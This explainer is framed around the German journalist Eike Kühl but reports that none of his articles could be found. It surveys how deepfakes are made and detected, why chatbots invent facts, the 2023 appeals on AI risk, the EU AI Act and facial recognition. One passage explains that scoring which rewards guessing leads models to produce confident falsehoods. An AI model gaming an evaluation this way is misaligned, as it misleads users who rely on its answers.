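# Eike Kühl's Zeit Online reporting on AI and digital policy

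## Who Eike Kühl is and how his articles can be read for views

Eike Kühl is reportedly a German technology journalist who writes for Zeit Online, the website of the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, but this is unconfirmed. A search found no author page, biography or article under his byline, free or paywalled. Such pages may still exist, because the search was short and covered only excerpts. His job title, the year he began, his other outlets, his opinions on AI and whether he still writes for the site in 2026 all remain unknown.

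In its terms of use, archived in 2016, Zeit Online identified itself as ZEIT ONLINE GmbH, the provider of the portals at zeit.de, with a postal address in Hamburg. The company also sold digital and audio subscriptions to the newspaper Die Zeit and offered the paper's print archive back to 1946. An undated masthead of Die Zeit lists the same company as operator of the newspaper's app, which has its own editorial head. *Tobias Dorfer*, a staff profile last edited in January 2019, calls Zeit Online one of Germany's largest news sites.

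The website and the newspaper are closely tied, and their names are no longer clearly distinct. By June 2026, articles on zeit.de carried "DIE ZEIT" as the name of the site. The site also holds the newspaper's archive, so a journalist may have written an article found there for either the website or the printed weekly.

The subject of an article also doesn't settle who wrote it, because several people can cover the same beat. The publisher Beltz's author page, *Sven Stockrahm*, describes Stockrahm as deputy head of Zeit Online's knowledge and digital section, where one would expect to find a technology reporter. Wolfangel (2023), in *The chatbot with a gut feeling*, wrote for Zeit Online about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot article from those years could therefore be by Wolfangel,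 Kühl or someone else.

An article can be attributed to a journalist by its byline, which zeit.de usually also records in the page's metadata, the descriptive data that browsers and search engines read. For example, the author entry for *Wie Muskeln den Körper heilen* ("How muscles heal the body") (Rauner, 2026) links to the writer's author page. *Wenn KI dabei hilft, KI zu finden* ("When AI helps to find AI") (Die Zeit, 2026), a news item about criticism of the Thuringian politician Mario Voigt, has no such entry. Unsigned news on a newspaper's website often comes from an agency such as dpa, the German wire service. Whether or not this item did, it doesn't show what any particular Zeit Online journalist thinks about AI.

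Author pages are the natural place to check a journalist's career. Die Zeit describes *Angelika Finkenwirth* (2014), another journalist's page, as offering information about her and all her texts on the site. A similar page for Kühl could give a dated list of his articles. The oldest would show that he had started by then, and a recent one would show that he was still publishing there. A long gap would be harder to interpret, since journalists take leave, move to editing or write for other outlets without leaving the first.

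How much an article reveals about Kühl's views depends on what kind of article it is, so even a complete list of his articles would not be a list of his opinions.

A writer's views are easiest to identify in a commentary, where the writer argues for a judgement under their own name. If Kühl wrote in a commentary that a law was too weak, a reader could attribute that view to him, at least at the time of publication. Reports and explainers are supposed to set out what happened or how something works, so a reader has to infer any opinion from the choice of subject, the people quoted and the wording.

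Wolfangel's article shows how easily that inference goes wrong. According to its summary, new language models are "outperforming human intuition, says a study". The words "says a study" attribute the claim to the researchers, so reading it as Wolfangel's own verdict on chatbots means ignoring them. The University of Stuttgart lists the article as a media appearance by Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher there. Wolfangel evidently thought the finding was worth reporting, but that alone doesn't establish a view of the models.

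German has subtler ways of keeping this distance. The summary of Rauner's article begins with the statement that muscles "gelten als" (are regarded as) the key to a long life, which leaves open whether the writer agrees. Reporters also use a special verb form, the subjunctive of reported speech, for other people's claims. For example, "die Software sei sicher" means that somebody said the software is safe, whereas "die Software ist sicher" asserts that it is. An English translation can easily lose this difference, making an attributed claim look like the journalist's own.

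The subject of a single article is weak evidence of the writer's views. An editor may have assigned it, or it may cover a product a company released that morning. A long run of articles would be stronger evidence, particularly if the writer kept returning to one danger when the news did not require it, or kept quoting the same critics and never the people they criticised. Even then, the pattern might reflect the section and its editors as much as the writer.

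Interviews need the most careful reading. The answers give the guest's opinions, and a hostile question may not reflect the interviewer's own belief, because part of the job is to put the other side's case. If Kühl interviewed a researcher who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, that would show that he found the researcher worth hearing, but not that he shared the fear.

Zeit.de marks Rauner's article as subscriber-only, but anyone can read its headline and summary. Editors often write or rewrite those lines, and they tend to sharpen them. Non-subscribers may therefore be able to tell which way a locked commentary leans, but they can't read the reasons and qualifications, where a columnist's actual position is usually found.

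## His reporting on chatbots, deepfakes and disinformation

No confirmed article shows what Kühl thinks about chatbots, deepfakes or election disinformation. But the subjects are well documented, and anyone who finds such an article will need to know what the technology could do at the time and which predictions about it came true.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The technique became widely known in 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted a pornographic video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot on a performer's body, and other users soon made similar clips. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) compared the clips with Facebook's struggle with made-up news stories and warned that fake video could be the next such threat.

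Comparing pornographic deepfakes to fake news, which works by deceiving its audience, captures only part of the harm. A deepfake can humiliate the woman in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The classic way to swap a face uses a pair of neural networks called an autoencoder. The first network, the encoder, compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from them. To put Anna's face on Berta's body, the maker trains one shared encoder on pictures of both women, plus a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder learns to record what the two faces have in common, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns what one woman looks like. The maker then runs every frame of Berta's video through the encoder and rebuilds it with Anna's decoder. This produces Anna's face with Berta's expressions, and software blends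 that face back into the frame.

*Deepfakes* (Bovenschulte, 2019), a briefing from the office that advises the German parliament on technology, describes another method, the generative adversarial network. One network produces fake images and a second tests whether they look real. Training uses the results to improve the first network until its fakes are convincing.

Both methods automate work that had been slow and expensive. A 20-second video at 25 frames per second contains 500 images, which an editor without such tools had to alter one by one. In one experiment that Bovenschulte cites, researchers used an ordinary commercial computer with a powerful graphics card. Training a network took 10 hours for a video of 256 by 256 pixels and 42 hours for one of 512 by 512. The larger size was still well below the resolution of a high-definition television, but it was good enough for the internet.

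Most people never had to set up such a network themselves. According to *Ohne mich. Sexualisierende Deepfakes* ("Count me out"), published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a program called FakeApp reduced the job to a few clicks, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times within weeks. The same text cites a 2019 analysis in which 96% of the deepfake videos online were sexually explicit. Such a count can include only the videos researchers find, but the share is so large that missing some would hardly change the result.

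Much of the early political debate was nonetheless about trust in the media and in democracy. Bovenschulte's briefing mentions pornographic films as the origin of deepfakes, but its discussion of the consequences is mostly about this trust. It describes two dangers: people may believe a fake video, or they may dismiss a real one because they know that fakes exist. The second danger gives a politician caught on camera a ready excuse, even when no deepfake is involved.

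Several of the briefing's predictions have held up well. In 2019 Bovenschulte called deepfakes mainly a future challenge and, with few exceptions, not yet a mass phenomenon. According to a paper on deepfakes from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, published in the term that began in 2025, many people have already come across them on social media. Some members of parliament have had their image or voice used without their consent. Bovenschulte also expected fakes to become better and take less effort to make, and they have. Makers can now choose among several kinds of model, including the diffusion models behind many image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

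Bovenschulte foresaw that detecting fake videos would be a race against their makers. One promising method in 2018 looked at blinking, because people in fake videos blinked unnaturally. Photographs mostly show people with their eyes open, so the networks had been trained on few images of closed eyes. A maker could fix this by adding pictures of people blinking to the training data, so an article from that time that recommended watching the eyes would be poor advice today.

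The predictions about democracy are much harder to check. The Bundestag paper names election campaigns and sexual abuse as areas of risk, but a deepfake that circulates during a campaign may not have changed anyone's vote. People also refused to believe inconvenient footage long before AI could fake it, so it is hard to say how much of today's distrust deepfakes have caused.

Misleading videos don't require AI either. Bovenschulte lists older tricks, such as making a crowd look bigger or rearranging an interview so that an answer appears to follow a different question. A report that calls every manipulated election video a deepfake would therefore exaggerate what AI has done.

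### Why chatbots invent facts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its tendency to produce falsehoods in confident, well-formed sentences soon became one of the main subjects of reporting on it. This tendency comes from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model learns many facts this way, because the fact that Paris is the capital of France helps it complete sentences about France. It also learns what a plausible sentence looks like, even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact.

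Someone who asks for the birthplace of an obscure poet may therefore get the wrong town, but a real one in the right country, in the style of an encyclopedia. The model was trained on thousands of such entries and can reproduce their form without having learned this detail. Fluent answers are most likely to be wrong about names, dates, quotations and titles, where many answers would sound equally natural and only one is right.

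Later training can reduce the problem or make it worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that doesn't, and usually better. Deducting points for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. Developers can also let a chatbot search the web before it answers, which helps if it finds a reliable page and reports it correctly.

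Chatbots still invent facts in 2026, so a 2022 article that warned readers to check chatbots' answers would still be right, but one that called the technology useless because of its errors would now look wrong.

The same weakness affects any search for Kühl's own work. A chatbot whose only information about him is that he is a German technology journalist could easily produce a believable headline and date for an article he never wrote.

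## His reporting on AI risk, the EU AI Act and facial recognition

There is no confirmed article by Kühl on AI risk, the EU AI Act or facial recognition. If one on the AI Act is found, its date will matter, because a 2021 article would discuss a draft with no separate rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, and a 2024 article would give start dates that lawmakers have since changed.

### The two warnings of 2023

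In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. According to DW, the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind.

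The letter's signatories wanted the labs to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the labs did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to force them to. Their other demands included new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The second appeal, which the Center for AI Safety published in May, was a single sentence. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or any other measure, which made the statement much easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

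Some critics of the March letter liked the idea but doubted that it would work. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell professor of digital and information law, said in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) that a pause was a good idea, but that the letter was vague and didn't take the problems of regulation seriously. One such problem is that nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before its training ends, so an inspector would struggle to enforce a ban on anything "more powerful than GPT-4". The signatories could answer that an open letter is not a draft law, and that they wanted regulators to work out such details.

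Other critics looked at who was behind the letter. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had linked its supporters to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral aims because so many people may live then. Some opponents trace longtermism to the eugenics movement. These links don't show that the warning was false, but they matter for priorities, because someone who counts trillions of possible future people will accept large sacrifices today to make extinction slightly less likely, which others may refuse to do.

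Some also suspected that the companies were acting out of self-interest. A firm that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises that power, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. That might explain why a chief executive signed in May, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, or for Bengio, a university professor.

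For journalists, the most important disagreement was over whether to focus on distant or present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their criticism of language models replied to the March letter within days. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, but alongside the fear that machines might one day replace humanity.

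The two concerns compete for space in a newspaper and time in a parliament, but much less over what to do. A law that forces a company to test its model, report accidents and pay for damage helps people harmed by the model's false claims today, and might also help against a more dangerous model later. A pause, by contrast, does nothing about the systems already in use.

No major lab paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Anyone who predicted that the letter would not stop the race was right, but that does not settle whether the danger was real. Models far more capable than GPT-4 have not caused a catastrophe on the scale the signatories feared, though many signatories were worried about even more capable systems.

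### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The Act regulates uses of AI according to how much harm they could do. It places almost no requirements on software that sorts holiday photos, but sets strict rules for employers that use similar technology to rank job applicants, because a mistake can keep somebody from getting a job.

A few uses of AI are illegal. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use it to give citizens a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment, or to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers later added a ban on apps that create fake nude pictures of real people, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026.

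High-risk uses rank below the banned ones and include recruitment, credit scoring, exams and much police work. Developers of such systems must assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

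A job applicant rejected by a program in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules, only on older data protection and anti-discrimination laws. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. The best reply is that applicants were already at risk, and that the delay rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare.

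The Commission's draft sorted AI by its purpose, which did not work for ChatGPT because a chatbot can write a poem, assess a job application or explain a medical result. Lawmakers therefore added rules for general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, in November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, because they feared that binding rules would hold back Europe's own AI companies. The rules became binding anyway, and since August 2025 the makers of new models have had to document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

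Makers of the largest models have additional duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten million billion billion), the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", one that could spread widely across society. Its maker must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists loss of human control, one of the main fears behind the 2023 appeals, among the risks to consider.

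Counting calculations partly solves the problem Grimmelmann points to. A company can estimate the number before training begins, when nobody can reliably measure the model's abilities. But the number is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. In response, the Commission can adjust the threshold or place a smaller model under the stricter rules.

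In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, according to a report by The Next Web that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several predictions that a journalist might have made in 2023 can now be compared with the law. The EU AI Act sets binding rules for the makers of chatbots, so a prediction that they would escape such rules was wrong. The postponement of the high-risk duties is good evidence for the prediction that industry pressure would weaken or delay the Act. The common complaint that the Act would severely harm European companies is harder to judge, partly because some of its most expensive requirements haven't started. The Act doesn't provide the protection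 against military AI that some people hoped for, because it doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

### Facial recognition

*Gesichtserkennung* (Opitz and Honegger, 2020) distinguishes between two uses of face recognition. Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its user's face with the one stored on the device. Identification tries to establish who an unknown person is by comparing their face with every face in a database. Most of the political argument is about identification, because a camera can capture a face without the person's knowledge or consent.

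Older facial recognition programs measured the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth and stored them as numbers. Modern ones use a neural network that learns which features to measure and turns each photo into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many pictures of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To identify a stranger, the program computes a list from the stranger's photo and looks for the closest lists in its database.

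Facial recognition estimates how similar two faces are and cannot give a certain yes or no, so somebody has to set the threshold for a match. A strict threshold misses people who are in the database, especially if the picture is dark or blurred, while a loose one produces more false matches.

The size of the database matters just as much. If a program confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 10,000 photos will almost never pick out the wrong person, but a search of three billion will return about 3,000 wrong pictures.

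The American company Clearview AI became notorious for a collection of roughly three billion pictures. According to Opitz and Honegger, its software searched public pages on sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, downloaded the pictures and scanned the faces, although this broke the platforms' terms of use. About 600 American authorities reportedly used the service. DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020) reported that the company had been selling it to local police for at least two years before the public learned of it.

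Clearview's database could contain anyone whose friend had posted a holiday picture, whereas a police photo archive mostly contains people whom officers have arrested or investigated. The best argument for using Clearview's database anyway is that in crimes such as child abuse, a face in a video may be the only clue to the victim's identity, and the victim is unlikely to be in any police archive.

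But face recognition also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Opitz and Honegger worry that people will stop going to demonstrations if they expect the police to identify and record them. They describe the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where demonstrators pointed lasers at cameras to disrupt face recognition. The protesters also used the technology to identify police officers, after which the authorities moved to restrict its private use.

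Opitz and Honegger add that the software makes more mistakes with the faces of Black people, women, older people, trans people and people with disabilities. Developers can reduce these differences with better training data. That would make false arrests less likely, but more accurate software would also make it harder for demonstrators to remain anonymous.

Germany's Federal Police tested live face recognition on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The interior ministry reported that the software recognised more than 80% of them and raised a false alarm in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, disputed that the trial was a success.

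Even by the ministry's figures, most alarms in a crowded station would be false. If 100,000 people pass through in a day and ten of them are wanted, a program that recognises 80% of wanted people will find eight. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it will also flag about 100 innocent people, so more than nine out of ten alarms will be wrong. Officers can clear up most of these mistakes by checking a passport, but they have to stop innocent people to do so.

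In October 2021 the European Parliament called for a ban on police face recognition that leads to mass surveillance in public places. The AI Act is a compromise that bars police from identifying people in real time in public spaces except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency officers may start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

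The rules for searching recorded video are looser. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect based on verifiable facts about the crime. This requirement is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so it will not apply until December 2027. Critics can argue that the distinction does little for a demonstrator if the police film the march today and search the recording tomorrow. Defenders can reply that looking for one attacker in a recording is closer to showing a photo to witnesses than to scanning everyone who walks past.

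Opitz and Honegger doubted in 2020 that anyone could really regulate facial recognition, because a camera used to find one face also captures all the others. Since February 2025, however, the Act has prohibited using AI to build or expand face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, which is how Clearview built its own.

That ban has become a problem for governments that want their police to compare a suspect's face with pictures online. *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* ("Do the police need a database for biometric matching?"), a technical report published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (Lewandowski, 2025), argues that national laws allowing this would conflict with the Act. The argument depends on whether such a search is possible without a database. A program could in principle do without one, but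 it would have to visit every website and download and analyse billions of pictures afresh for each suspect. Search engines prepare an index in advance to avoid this.

The program can find a particular suspect only if it has already collected the faces of people who aren't suspected. This weakens an argument a government might make, that the Act prohibits only indiscriminate collection and a search for one suspect is targeted.
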